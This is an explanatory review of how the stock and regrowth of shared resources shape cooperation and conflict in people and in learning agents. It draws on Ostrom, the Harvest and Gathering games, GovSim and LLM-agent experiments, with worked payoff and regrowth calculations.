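# How resource abundance and depletion shape cooperation among learning agents

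## Shared resources, social dilemmas and learning agents

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using and in which each unit taken is no longer available to others. Examples include fisheries, groundwater basins, grazing land, irrigation canals and an energy reserve shared by several households. Many such resources renew themselves. The stock (the amount present) produces regrowth, and users can live off that regrowth as long as they leave enough stock behind. If they take more than regrows, they shrink the stock and usually the next year's regrowth too. The size of the stock and its rate of regrowth therefore affect whether users quarrel, hold back or use up the resource. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have studied this in people for decades. Computer scientists now study it in artificial agents, some of which learn by trial and error while others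 run on large language models.

### Why one more unit pays

The usual illustration is a shared pasture, which *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) traces to William Forster Lloyd's 1833 lectures. Suppose ten herders use a pasture that is already crowded. One more cow earns its owner 100 euros a season, but it eats grass that the other cattle need. This costs the herders 150 euros in total, or 15 each. The owner therefore gains 85 euros, while the other nine lose 135 between them. Adding a cow brings its owner the same 85 euros whatever the neighbours do, so every herder adds one. Each then earns 100 euros but loses 15 for each of the ten new cows, a net loss of 50.

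A sole owner would bear the full damage of 150 and would not buy the cow. With two herders, each bears only 75, so both buy. In general, each of N users bears 1/N of the damage, so each has less private reason for restraint as the group grows.

The herders are in a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002) gives three conditions for a social dilemma: the selfish choice pays the individual more whatever the others choose, it always harms the others, and the total harm to them exceeds the individual's profit. The pasture meets all three, with 135 euros of harm to the other herders against 85 euros of profit. These figures assume that an extra cow does 150 euros of damage. On a half-empty pasture, the cow eats grass that no other animal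 would have eaten, so the damage is close to zero and there is no dilemma.

### Hardin's ruin and Ostrom's exceptions

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the example of the shared pasture famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He set a herdsman's gain from adding one more animal at nearly +1 and the loss at "only a fraction of −1", and concluded that all herdsmen would keep adding animals until they ruined the land. He thought a commons might work for centuries while war, poaching and disease kept people and cattle well below the carrying capacity, the largest number the land can support. The tragedy starts when those checks fall away, so Hardin's prediction is about scarcity. He proposed private property where fencing is possible, and otherwise "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected".

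Even on paper, ruin does not follow if the same users meet again and again. Let the ten herders face their choice every season, and let them agree that one breach ends restraint for good. A cheat gains 85 euros once and then loses 50 in every later season. Li and colleagues give the condition under which cheating stops paying:

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

Here δ is the weight a herder puts on next season's income relative to this season's, T the payoff from being the only one to cheat (85), R the payoff when all hold back (0) and P the payoff when nobody does (−50). The herders can sustain restraint if δ is at least 85/135, about 0.63. But the agreement is fragile because a dry year can look like cheating, and under a rule with no forgiveness, cooperation then ends even if nobody cheated.

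The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reviewed a large collection of case studies of fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. She found many groups that had kept a shared resource productive for generations, often without a government or a private owner in charge. Their rules differed from place to place, so no single rule explained their success. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she proposed eight more general "design principles" that the lasting arrangements had in common.

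*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked the principles against 91 later studies and, in more detail, 77 cases. It split three of the principles in two. A case counts as supporting a principle if the community succeeded with the principle in place or failed without it, and as evidence against it otherwise.

| Principle, in plain words | Cases in favour for each case against |
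|---|---|
| 1a. Everyone knows who may use the resource | 5.3 |
| 1b. Everyone knows where the resource begins and ends | 2.2 |
| 2a. The rules on taking suit local conditions | 5.0 |
| 2b. Those who put in more work or money get more out | 10.0 |
| 3. Most users have a say in changing the rules | 2.8 |
| 4a. Someone watches the resource and its users | 3.8 |
| 4b. The watchers are users, or answer to them | 11.7 |
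| 5. Penalties start small and grow with the offence | 2.3 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 3.2 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 2.2 |
| 8. Larger systems have several layers of organisation | 2.0 |

The 91 studies averaged 3.73 on a scale from one (highly unsupportive) to five (highly supportive). The nine purely theoretical ones averaged 2.33, which means much of the criticism came from studies without field data of their own. The most common complaint in these studies was that the boundary principle is too rigid. Herding groups in the Sahel, for instance, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go.

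These numbers are respectable, but they are correlations, and the direction of causation is sometimes doubtful. One study in the review, covering 95 Indian forests, found that forests with guards were in worse condition, because villagers tended to hire guards after a forest had deteriorated. Shortage can also change what makes a good rule. In the Taos Valley of New Mexico, communal irrigation systems divide water in proportion to land when it is plentiful, but switch to ensuring that every member has enough to survive when it runs short.

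Ostrom's finding is compatible with Hardin's arithmetic but refutes the assumption that users cannot change the game they are in. People can meet, bargain, watch each other and write rules. An artificial agent can do only what its designers have made possible, and whether it uses those options depends on how it learns.

### Markov games

Many of the experiments with artificial agents take place in what mathematicians call a Markov game. At each moment the game is in some state. In the apple orchard that Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built for this purpose, the state includes where the players stand and which apples remain. Each player sees part of the state, and all of them act at once. The state and their joint actions then fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward that each player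 gets. "Markov" means that the present state is enough to work out those odds, so that earlier history adds nothing. Each player i tries to maximise its expected discounted reward,

$$V^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r^i_t\right]$$

where $r^i_t$ is its reward at step t and γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less.

Cooperation in such a game is a property of an agent's whole policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes, because eating one apple is neither selfish nor restrained by itself. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, therefore compare average returns. For the game to be a dilemma, an agent must do better when all cooperate than when all defect, and better than when it alone cooperates. Defecting must also beat cooperating either when few others cooperate (which they call fear) or when many do (greed). This test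 is looser than that of Kopelman and colleagues, which requires selfishness to benefit the individual more in every case.

### Two kinds of agent, two kinds of learning

A reinforcement-learning agent learns its policy by trial and error from a numerical reward. Perolat and colleagues gave each player its own neural network, which estimates the reward still to come from each available action. The usual name for the method is deep Q-learning. Most of the time the player takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then it acts at random, which lets it discover moves it has not tried. After each step the training procedure shifts the estimate Q(o, a), for observation o and action a, towards

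$$r + \gamma \max_b Q(o', b)$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the new situation o′. Over more than a thousand episodes of about a thousand steps each, random wandering turns into skilled harvesting.

That formula includes no other players because the method was built for a single agent. When several such agents train together, each treats the others as part of the environment, even though they are learning too. A habit that worked while the others were clumsy beginners may stop working once they have become fast. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) calls this approach naive multi-agent learning because it ignores the other agents' learning.

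A language-model agent makes its decisions through a program that prompts a large language model. In Guo and colleagues' orchards, the program prompts the model at every step. The prompt contains the rules the model needs to reply, a view of the nearby squares, a record of what the agent has found out and done, and the agent's own notes. The model replies with one action and at most one change to the notes. There are five trials of up to 400 steps, all on the same map. After each trial, the model condenses the notes into a short list of lessons for the next. The agent therefore gets at most 2,000 steps of experience, compared with more than a million for Perolat and colleagues' agents.

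Such an agent can still change its behaviour a lot. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the test, worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow, and their orchards lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, nearly all of these agents had concluded that the others would strip the trees anyway. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays". The model's network did not change, so the lesson was stored only in the notes and would be lost if they were deleted.

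*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to change a language model's behaviour. Trial-and-error training changes its weights, the numbers inside the network, whereas notes and records change only its context, the text it is given. On 109 tasks such as fixing software and querying databases, keeping past attempts in the context raised a small model's average success from 28.8% to 49.4%, and also updating the weights through reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, raised it to 51.6%. The agents that relied on context alone looked things up less often, but they also frequently skipped checking the task at hand. These agents worked alone and shared no resource. If harvesting agents have the same habit, they could miss a fall in the stock since they last took notes.

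The agents in Perolat and colleagues' study began by moving at random and learned only from reward how to treat apples and rivals. A language model already has habits from its training, and it receives its goal as a written instruction. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) instructed each agent to keep its own electricity service running.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests whether models adjust their cooperation to the risk of loss. Six players start with 40 units each and may pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. A player who pays a fair share of 20 keeps 20 for certain if the group reaches its target, while one who pays nothing, and so causes the group to miss it, keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Paying is therefore worthwhile only when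 p is above one half, so a player who weighs the risk should cooperate more when p is high. The models' cooperation did not adapt in this way.

When reinforcement-learning agents exhaust a resource, the outcome is mostly evidence about incentives, because their behavior was shaped by what was rewarded in training. With language-model agents, the prompt's wording and the model's tendencies may also be causes. The distinction is not absolute, because developers can train a language model by reinforcement learning inside a social dilemma. *Learning Robust Social Strategies* does this with a method that accounts for the other players' learning, and the resulting agents cooperate and punish greedy partners.

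### Four measures of a group

One agent's score is a poor measure of how a group is doing. For their orchard experiments, which introduced the Harvest game, Perolat and colleagues defined four measures over N agents and an episode of T steps, where $R^i$ is agent i's total reward. In practice, they average each measure over many episodes.

Efficiency is the group's reward per step:

$$U = \frac{\sum_i R^i}{T}$$

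Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}$$

Sustainability is the average time at which rewards arrive, where $t^i$ is the mean step at which agent i collects something:

$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i t^i$$

Peace concerns tagging, which means hitting another agent with a beam that removes it from the game for a set time. It is the average number of agents still in play, with $I^i_t$ equal to 1 if agent i is out at step t and 0 otherwise:

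$$P = \frac{NT - \sum_i \sum_t I^i_t}{T}$$

Suppose two agents, Ann and Bob, play an episode of 100 steps. Ann collects 30 apples, at step 20 on average. Bob collects 10, at step 40 on average, and spends 25 steps out of the game. Efficiency is 40/100 = 0.4, and equality is 1 − 40/160 = 0.75. Sustainability is (20 + 40)/2 = 30, compared with about 50 for an even harvest over the whole episode. Peace is 175/100 = 1.75 out of a possible 2.

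These measures need careful interpretation. Equality has a minimum of 1/N, which occurs when one agent takes everything. Sustainability reflects when agents eat, not how much is left, so a group that finds a few apples late can score well. Efficiency is the most misleading measure when the supply varies, because selfish agents in a rich orchard can collect more apples per step than restrained agents in a poor one. A drop in efficiency between the two therefore does not prove that cooperation has got worse. Guo and colleagues also record the step at which an agent eats the last apple. This shows directly whether the resource survived, but it also depends on the initial supply and the rate of regrowth.

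## What scarcity means: stock, regrowth and demand

Researchers can make a resource such as apples scarce by reducing the initial supply, slowing regrowth, raising what each user needs, or adding users. All of these are called scarcity, but a result about one kind need not hold for another. For example, catches are small both in a rich lake that has been overfished and in a naturally poor one, but letting the fish recover can improve the catch only in the rich lake.

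### Four regrowth rules

In Gathering, a two-player apple-collecting game, an apple reappears a fixed number of steps after someone eats it, so harvesting cannot damage the supply. If an orchard has ten apple spots and each takes 20 steps to refill, the players can collect at most one apple every two steps on average. They reach that maximum only by eating each apple as soon as it appears, because an uneaten apple delays the next one. Restraint therefore reduces the total harvest, and scarcity means a long wait between apples.

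In Harvest, the orchard game of Perolat and colleagues, the chance that an empty spot grows a new apple depends on how many apples remain nearby. At each step the chance is 0 if there are none, and it rises from 0.01 through 0.05 to 0.1 as the number of nearby apples increases. The average wait for a new apple is therefore 100 steps in a nearly bare patch and 10 in a well-stocked one. If players strip a patch completely, it stays bare until the game resets. A full patch grows nothing either, because it has no empty spots, so players do best by keeping their patches well stocked but not full. Regrowth depends on where the apples are as well as how many there are, because empty spots refill faster near a cluster than near a lone apple.

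Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, use a simpler rule in GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a fishing lake. Whatever the fishers leave at the end of the month doubles, up to the 100 tons that the lake can hold:

$$h_{t+1} = \min\big(100,\; 2(h_t - X_t)\big)$$

Here h is the stock and X the total catch. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. From a full lake, the five can take 10 tons each, because the remaining 50 double to 100. After twelve months each has 120 tons. If they take 12 tons each instead, the stock drops to 80, then to 40, and in the third month they share the last 40 tons, leaving each with a total of 32. A single month of overfishing does less harm. With 80 tons in the lake, a total catch of 40 keeps the stock where it is and a catch of 30 refills the lake.

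Real populations seldom double at full speed until they hit a ceiling. The standard model in fishery economics, which Li and colleagues set out in their review, has growth slow down gradually as the environment fills up. The regrowth per period is

$$rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

where S is the stock, K the carrying capacity and r the growth rate of a very small stock. This is the logistic rule. When S is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the stock grows by nearly the full fraction r. When S is close to K, the bracket is close to 0 and growth almost stops. In between lies a maximum. The slope of the curve, r(1 − 2S/K), is zero at S = K/2, and putting that stock into the formula gives a regrowth of rK/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest amount that users can take every period without shrinking the stock. In the GovSim lake, the corresponding figure is 50 tons a month.

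### Demand against yield

A yield of 50 tons is plenty for two fishers and too little for twenty. The demand-to-yield ratio, ρ, accounts for this by dividing what users need per period, D, by the maximum sustainable yield:

$$\rho = \frac{D}{rK/4}$$

The resource is scarce when this ratio is above 1. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the ratio to set up their shared energy reserve, which holds 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Each of four households needs 2.75 kWh per round beyond what it produces, so total demand is 11 kWh per round. They kept demand fixed and varied only r. The last column of the table shows what would happen to a half-full reserve if the households drew all 11 kWh every round, ignoring battery wear.

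| Growth rate r | Maximum sustainable yield (kWh) | Demand-to-yield ratio | Reserve, starting from 30 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.917 | 13.75 | 0.8 | rises to 43.4 and stays there |
| 0.733 | 11.00 | 1.0 | stays at 30 |
| 0.611 | 9.17 | 1.2 | is empty after ten rounds |

At the slowest growth rate, the households are only 1.83 kWh short in the first round. The reserve regrows before they draw on it, so it goes from 30 to 39.17 and then down to 28.17. Repeating the calculation gives the following:

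| Round | Stock at the start | Regrowth | Stock after drawing 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 9.2 | 28.2 |
| 3 | 26.3 | 9.0 | 24.3 |
| 5 | 22.2 | 8.5 | 19.7 |
| 7 | 16.8 | 7.4 | 13.2 |
| 9 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0 (only 3.0 available) |

The reserve loses less than 2 kWh in each of the first three rounds but 6.6 kWh in the ninth, because the growth curve is flat near its peak and steeper at lower stock levels. By the end of round 3, the stock has fallen by 19%, but regrowth in the next round is only 4% below its starting value. A user who watches the inflow rather than the stock would see hardly any sign of trouble. To hold the reserve steady, the households would have to cut their use by 17% at the start, by a third by round 7 and by 60% by round 9.

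### A low stock is not the same as slow regrowth

Imposed scarcity comes from the environment, for example when a drought lowers r, while depletion comes from users taking more than grows back. In the example with r = 0.611, the environment makes the reserve scarce and the households then deplete it. Either can happen alone. If the households at r = 0.917 needed only 11 kWh a round but drew 15, they would deplete a reserve that could have met their needs indefinitely.

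Depletion can also outlast the excess that caused it, because the demand-to-yield ratio compares demand with peak regrowth and says nothing about the present stock. Under the logistic rule, regrowth equals demand at two stock levels:

$$S = \frac{K}{2}\left(1 \pm \sqrt{1 - \rho}\right)$$

With ρ = 0.8 and K = 60, these levels are 43.4 and 16.6 kWh. A reserve that starts above 16.6 moves towards 43.4, while one that starts below 16.6 shrinks to zero, even though it counts as abundant by the ratio. At 15 kWh, regrowth is only 10.3 against a demand of 11. With ρ = 1, the two levels meet at 30, so the reserve in the middle row of the first table survives only as long as nothing pushes it below half full.

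Users cannot tell from the inflow alone which kind of shortage they have. A half-full reserve with r = 0.611 regrows 9.17 kWh in a round, and so does a reserve with r = 0.917 that its users have run down to 12.7 kWh. One round without withdrawals lifts the run-down reserve to 21.8, above the critical 16.6, after which it recovers even if everyone draws their full 11 again. The slow reserve is already regrowing as fast as it can, so no period of rest will raise its sustainable yield above 9.17. Its users have to reduce their demand or find energy elsewhere.

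The starting stock also seems to affect how people behave. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs of people extracted a renewable resource in continuous time. Some pairs settled at a high stock and others at a low one. Simple rules of thumb did about as well for the resource as the best equilibrium, where an equilibrium is an outcome in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Aggressive strategies were sensitive to the starting stock, which suggests that starting with a healthy stock could improve the result even if regrowth stayed the same.

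### When there is a dilemma at all

If the households need only 11 kWh, a ratio of 0.8 poses no dilemma as long as the stock is above 16.6, because everyone can take what they need without depleting the reserve. Many experiments have no such limit on demand. An agent that earns a reward for every apple wants all of them, however fast they regrow. Selfish users of this kind may still spare a resource, but only if their own share of its future regrowth is worth more to them than what they could take now.

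Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *The social and ecological determinants of common pool resource sustainability*, worked this out in a model and then tested it in the laboratory. In the model, selfish users preserve the resource indefinitely if it regrows fast enough, and deplete it if it regrows more slowly. Chapman (2017), in *Decision Making in a Dynamic Common Pool Resource Experiment*, gives the regrowth rule. If users leave X tokens in a group account, the next period starts with

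$$X + \beta(360 - X)$$

tokens, where β is the growth rate. If they leave fewer than 30, the account does not refill.

The growth rate β affects whether a user gains by taking the last tokens. If four users harvest the account down to 30 tokens every period and β = 0.5, it regains 165 tokens each time, or about 41 per user. A user who also takes the last 30 gains 30 tokens once but loses about 41 in the next period alone. With β = 0.05, the account regains only 16.5 tokens, about 4 per user, and taking the last 30 becomes tempting. Leaving them is then better for the user only if they value next period's tokens at least 0.88 times as much as this period's, compared with 0.42 when β = 0.5. Both calculations assume that the other three users leave the 30 tokens alone.

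Before the laboratory game, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measured how willing each participant was to follow a rule at a cost. Participants moved a figure across a screen past five red traffic lights, and lost money by waiting at them. The experimenters then grouped people by their results. According to Chapman, when the resource regrew quickly, groups needed some rule-followers to preserve it, but not every member had to be one. With slow regrowth, only groups made up entirely of strong rule-followers preserved it.

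The model was therefore wrong in both directions, since some groups destroyed a resource that it predicted selfish players would keep, and others kept one that it predicted selfish players would destroy. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov call favourable ecological conditions "necessary but insufficient", which seems to conflict with the success of some groups under slow regrowth. It is safer to conclude that only certain kinds of group can sustain a slowly regrowing resource, and that such groups rarely form by chance. Their working paper, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2013), reports that putting similar people together made the resource easier to manage. Who else is in the group probably matters as much as personal character. In an earlier experiment, Kimbrough found that groups of rule-followers kept up high contributions to a shared fund, while contributions fell over time in groups of rule-breakers.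 In unsorted groups, the two types behaved alike.

How fast a resource must regrow also depends on its users. *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* proves that taking as much as possible is an equilibrium if the players are numerous enough or impatient enough, or if each can harvest enough. Even a productive resource has infinitely many equilibria, including some that hold the stock close to its efficient level for as long as one likes. Fast growth therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Chapman's review of earlier experiments describes one in which groups earned less when their members could harvest more. When James Walker and colleagues gave each participant 10 tokens to invest in a shared resource or elsewhere, groups earned 37.2% of the possible surplus, compared with 3.2% when each participant had 25 tokens.

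A known end date can bring the dilemma back however fast the resource grows. In Chapman's own experiment, groups of four drew on an account of 32 lab dollars for 20 rounds. If each member took 4, the remaining 16 doubled, refilling the account. A group that did this for 19 rounds and emptied the account in the last would earn 84 lab dollars per person. But any money left in the final round is lost. A dollar left in the round before roughly doubles, but the player who left it can expect to get only a quarter of the result, so a selfish player takes it immediately. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so selfish players would empty the account in the first round and get 8 each. In practice, some groups kept the account going to the end and others exhausted it early.

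Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how much selfish optimisers must value the future to preserve the energy reserve. The optimisers could share surplus energy or switch off some of their appliances. When demand exceeded the maximum sustainable yield, they kept the reserve at least half full if they gave each round 0.95 of the weight of the one before. With a weight of 0.90, they let it fall, on average, to 36% below the half-full level when demand was 1.1 times the maximum sustainable yield, and to 58% below it when demand was 1.2 times the yield. When demand was 0.8 or 1.0 times the yield, they preserved the reserve with either weight. Impatience can also ruin a resource that has only one user. Li and colleagues point out that the owner of a lake may profit most by selling all the fish if the money would grow faster elsewhere than the fish do, so depletion alone does not prove that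 there was a social dilemma.

Those households could live with a ratio of 1.2 because some of their demand was flexible and the utility grid supplied the rest. The same ratio is more serious when users need a fixed minimum to survive. The five fishers in GovSim emptied the lake in three months by catching 12 tons each a month. If they did so out of greed, they were in a dilemma, and an agreement to take 10 tons each would have made all of them better off. But if each needs 12 tons a month to stay alive, the same agreement starves all five. Together they need 60 tons a month and the lake yields 50, enough for four of them at most. Limiting the catch can preserve the fish, but at least one fisher must still go without.

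## Fighting over a resource that cannot be exhausted: the Gathering game

The two players in Gathering cannot damage the supply of apples, so they can only compete for the apples it produces. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced the game in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* to find out whether learning agents start to fight when apples are scarce.

### Apples and a beam

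Two agents move around a small grid and get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. They can also fire a beam in a straight line, and an agent hit twice is out of the game for a set time. Agents get no reward or penalty for firing the beam or hitting a rival. Each agent had its own deep Q-network and trained for 40 million steps, divided into 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps.

Leibo and colleagues repeated the training with different respawn times for apples and different removal times for tagged agents. They measured aggression as the number of times an agent fired, divided by the time that both agents were in play. Agents fired more when apples were slow to return and when a tagged rival stayed away longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the rate of fire, it almost always increased it.

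The number of shots an agent fires is an imperfect measure of harm, because an accurate agent needs fewer shots to do the same harm. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) evolved simulated creatures that could kill each other for food. Creatures with vision attacked less often than blind ones, but about three quarters of their attacks killed.

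### Why agents learn to shoot

Tagging a rival lets an agent eat apples that the rival would otherwise have eaten. We can roughly estimate when this is worthwhile in an orchard with ten apple spots. We assume that an agent can pick at most 0.4 apples per step because it has to walk between them, and that it needs ten steps to line up a rival and hit it twice, during which it eats nothing.

If each apple takes 20 steps to return, the orchard yields 0.5 apples per step, or 0.25 for each of two peaceful agents. An agent on its own gets 0.4. An attacker gives up 2.5 apples to make the attack, then gains an extra 0.15 for every step the rival is away. It ends up 1.25 apples ahead if the rival is out for 25 steps, but loses one apple overall if the rival is out for only 10. The table shows the same calculation for other respawn times.

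| Steps for an apple to return | Yield per step | Each agent's share in peace | One agent alone | Shortest removal that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | none |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 17 steps |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | just over 10 steps |
| 80 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | just over 10 steps |

In the first row, an agent cannot eat any faster with its rival gone, so an attack only wastes time. Leibo and colleagues give the same reason for the peaceful behavior they observed when apples were very abundant. The table also suggests that scarcity has a limited effect. Once a single agent can eat everything the orchard grows, further scarcity reduces an attacker's losses and gains in the same proportion. If agents fire even more beyond that point, it may be because they have little else to do while they wait for an apple.

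The agents learned to fire by trial and error, not by making this calculation. Early in training, they sometimes hit a rival by accident and then ate more apples than usual. The Q-learning update passes the value of those apples back, one step at a time, to the shots that came before them. After enough episodes, the network's estimated value of firing can exceed that of walking to the next apple.

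### From trained policies to a payoff matrix

More shooting does not by itself make Gathering a social dilemma. For a game in which two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting, Leibo and colleagues use a standard test based on four payoffs. R is what each player gets if both cooperate and P what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator S. The game is a social dilemma if

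$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S$$

and at least one of the following also holds:

$$T > R \;\text{(greed)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad P > S \;\text{(fear)}$$

The third inequality rules out games where players would do as well or better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. Players may defect out of greed, to exploit a cooperator, or out of fear, to avoid being exploited. Three classic games involve different combinations of these motives.

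| Game | R | T | S | P | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | both |

No single action in Gathering counts as cooperation. In a *sequential social dilemma*, a Markov game, whole policies replace the two choices to cooperate or defect, and the long-run rewards from those policies meet the same conditions for a social dilemma. Leibo and colleagues used policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They then sampled two cooperators, two defectors, or one of each to play together for one episode at a time. They used the average rewards to estimate an empirical payoff matrix for each combination of respawn time and removal time in the experiment.

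In the orchard with the 20-step respawn, for example, two peaceful agents collect 250 apples each over 1,000 steps. An aggressor facing a peaceful agent repeatedly spends ten steps attacking and then eats alone for 25, collecting 286 apples in total. Its victim eats only during the attacks and gets 114. If both are aggressive and take turns winning, each gets 143. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, because T > R > P > S and 2R = 500 is more than T + S = 400.

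With the 10-step respawn, R rises to 400 while the other three payoffs stay the same. Greed disappears because 286 is now less than 400. Fear remains because an agent that faces an aggressor still gets 143 by fighting and 114 by ignoring it, so the game is now a Stag Hunt. In this simplified orchard, abundance makes peace stable between agents that are already peaceful, but it does not protect a peaceful agent from an aggressive one.

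In the Gathering experiment, some combinations of apple respawn time and the time a tagged agent was removed produced no dilemma. Most of the others produced a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed, the incentive to exploit a peaceful agent, came from the chance to have all the apples. Fear, the incentive to avoid being exploited, arose because two aggressive agents usually tagged each other in turn, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressor never did.

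According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the advantage of this method is that researchers measure the dilemma instead of assuming it. But the measurement covers only the policies they include. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes the technique as restricting each player to a choice between fixed policies. In Gathering, the cooperative policies were trained where attacks were rarer, so they probably had less practice at dodging. This inexperience may explain some of their loss against an aggressor, in which case the matrix overstates how much a player loses by being peaceful.

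### Patient agents attack more

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents and found that those that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, except when apples were so abundant that nobody had a reason to attack. Patience helped to preserve the shared resource in the examples of the herders and the energy reserve, but in Gathering it encourages attacks, because the attacker gives up apples now to eat more of them later. In the orchard with a 20-step respawn and a 25-step removal, an attack is worth about +0.6 apples to an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and about −1.1 to an agent with a factor of 0.9.

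Patient herders can keep the peace by threatening to retaliate, but these agents could hardly do so. Each chose its action from what it could see at that moment, so it could not retaliate for an earlier attack unless the attack had left a visible trace. The finding therefore applies to patient agents without a memory and does not show that patience makes agents aggressive in general.

More experience, by contrast, reduced aggression. Each agent trained on a constantly refreshed store of recent steps, and agents with a store of one million steps were less aggressive than agents with 100,000. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience improves an agent's dodging more than its aiming, which makes attacks less rewarding.

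### Network size and the Wolfpack game

Agents with larger neural networks fired more often. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, their popular account, that this held "no matter how we vary the scarcity of apples". The newspaper Business Standard introduced the finding with "Rather chillingly" and described these agents as more intelligent.

In the original paper's explanation, tagging a rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, and a larger network can learn it better. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to tag the rival it has to track and hit a moving target. The standard network had only two hidden layers of 32 units each, so even a modest skill could be hard for it to learn.

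A second game supports this explanation. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey that either can catch alone. When one touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Here, cooperating takes more skill than hunting alone. Some pairs learned to find each other first and then hunt together. In others, the wolf that found the prey waited for its partner before making the capture. A larger bonus for joint captures or a wider radius led to more joint captures.

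In Wolfpack, unlike in Gathering, agents with larger networks cooperated more, so network size seems to help with whichever behaviour is harder to carry out. Patience and experience worked in the same direction in both games. Patient wolves hunted alone more often, and wolves with a larger store of experience did so less. A payoff matrix does not show which choice is harder to learn, so both games can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma even though they differ in this respect. Under some settings, Wolfpack also produced Chicken and Stag Hunt.

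*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports a loosely similar result in a setting without shooting. Agents decided independently whether to try to use a resource of limited capacity. When capacity was scarce, using reinforcement learning or a mix of different language models increased overload. When agents formed groups, the risk of overload fell.

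### Does scarcity breed conflict?

Leibo and colleagues concluded that conflict may emerge from competition for scarce resources and is less likely when resources are plentiful. The experiment supports this conclusion for Gathering. Aggression also depended on how long a hit kept the rival away, which the popular summary, that scarcity breeds conflict, leaves out. Scarcity gives agents something to gain from a rival's absence, but they also need an easy and effective way to remove the rival. In the example orchard, agents with very few apples still have no reason to attack if a removal lasts less than ten steps.

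Other games have different rules for shooting. In the version of Harvest used in Gao and Ventresca's *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026), the shooter loses 1 for firing and the victim loses 50 when hit, so a shot is closer to costly punishment than to a way of clearing the field without a penalty. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes a game in which two agents could tag each other in the same step. Some pairs repeatedly removed each other, so neither ate anything, until the researchers changed the rule. That game is also called Gathering, but its apples regrow much as they do in Harvest, so its results belong with those on Harvest.

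The scarcity in Leibo and colleagues' game was also mild in that an agent with few apples had a low score but did not starve. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on how agents behave when they need a minimum amount of a resource to survive. Some language-model experiments do include such a minimum.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write a program to control all ten agents in a larger Gathering orchard, then improve it over three rounds of feedback. With about 120 apple spots and a respawn time of 25 steps, this orchard can yield at most about 4.8 apples per step. The best programs, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, collected 4.59 per step. One successful design assigned each agent the apples it could reach before anyone else and never fired the beam. Another divided the map into fixed strips but included rules for chasing and shooting rivals, which wasted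 moves.

A simple hand-written program, in which every agent walked to the nearest apple and never fired, collected only 1.29 apples per step. This was little more than a quarter of the best result, presumably because the agents kept heading for the same apples. Leibo and colleagues had noted that even cooperative agents may need to coordinate for this reason. Most of the gain in the larger orchard came from dividing up the work, which a measure based on beam use does not detect.

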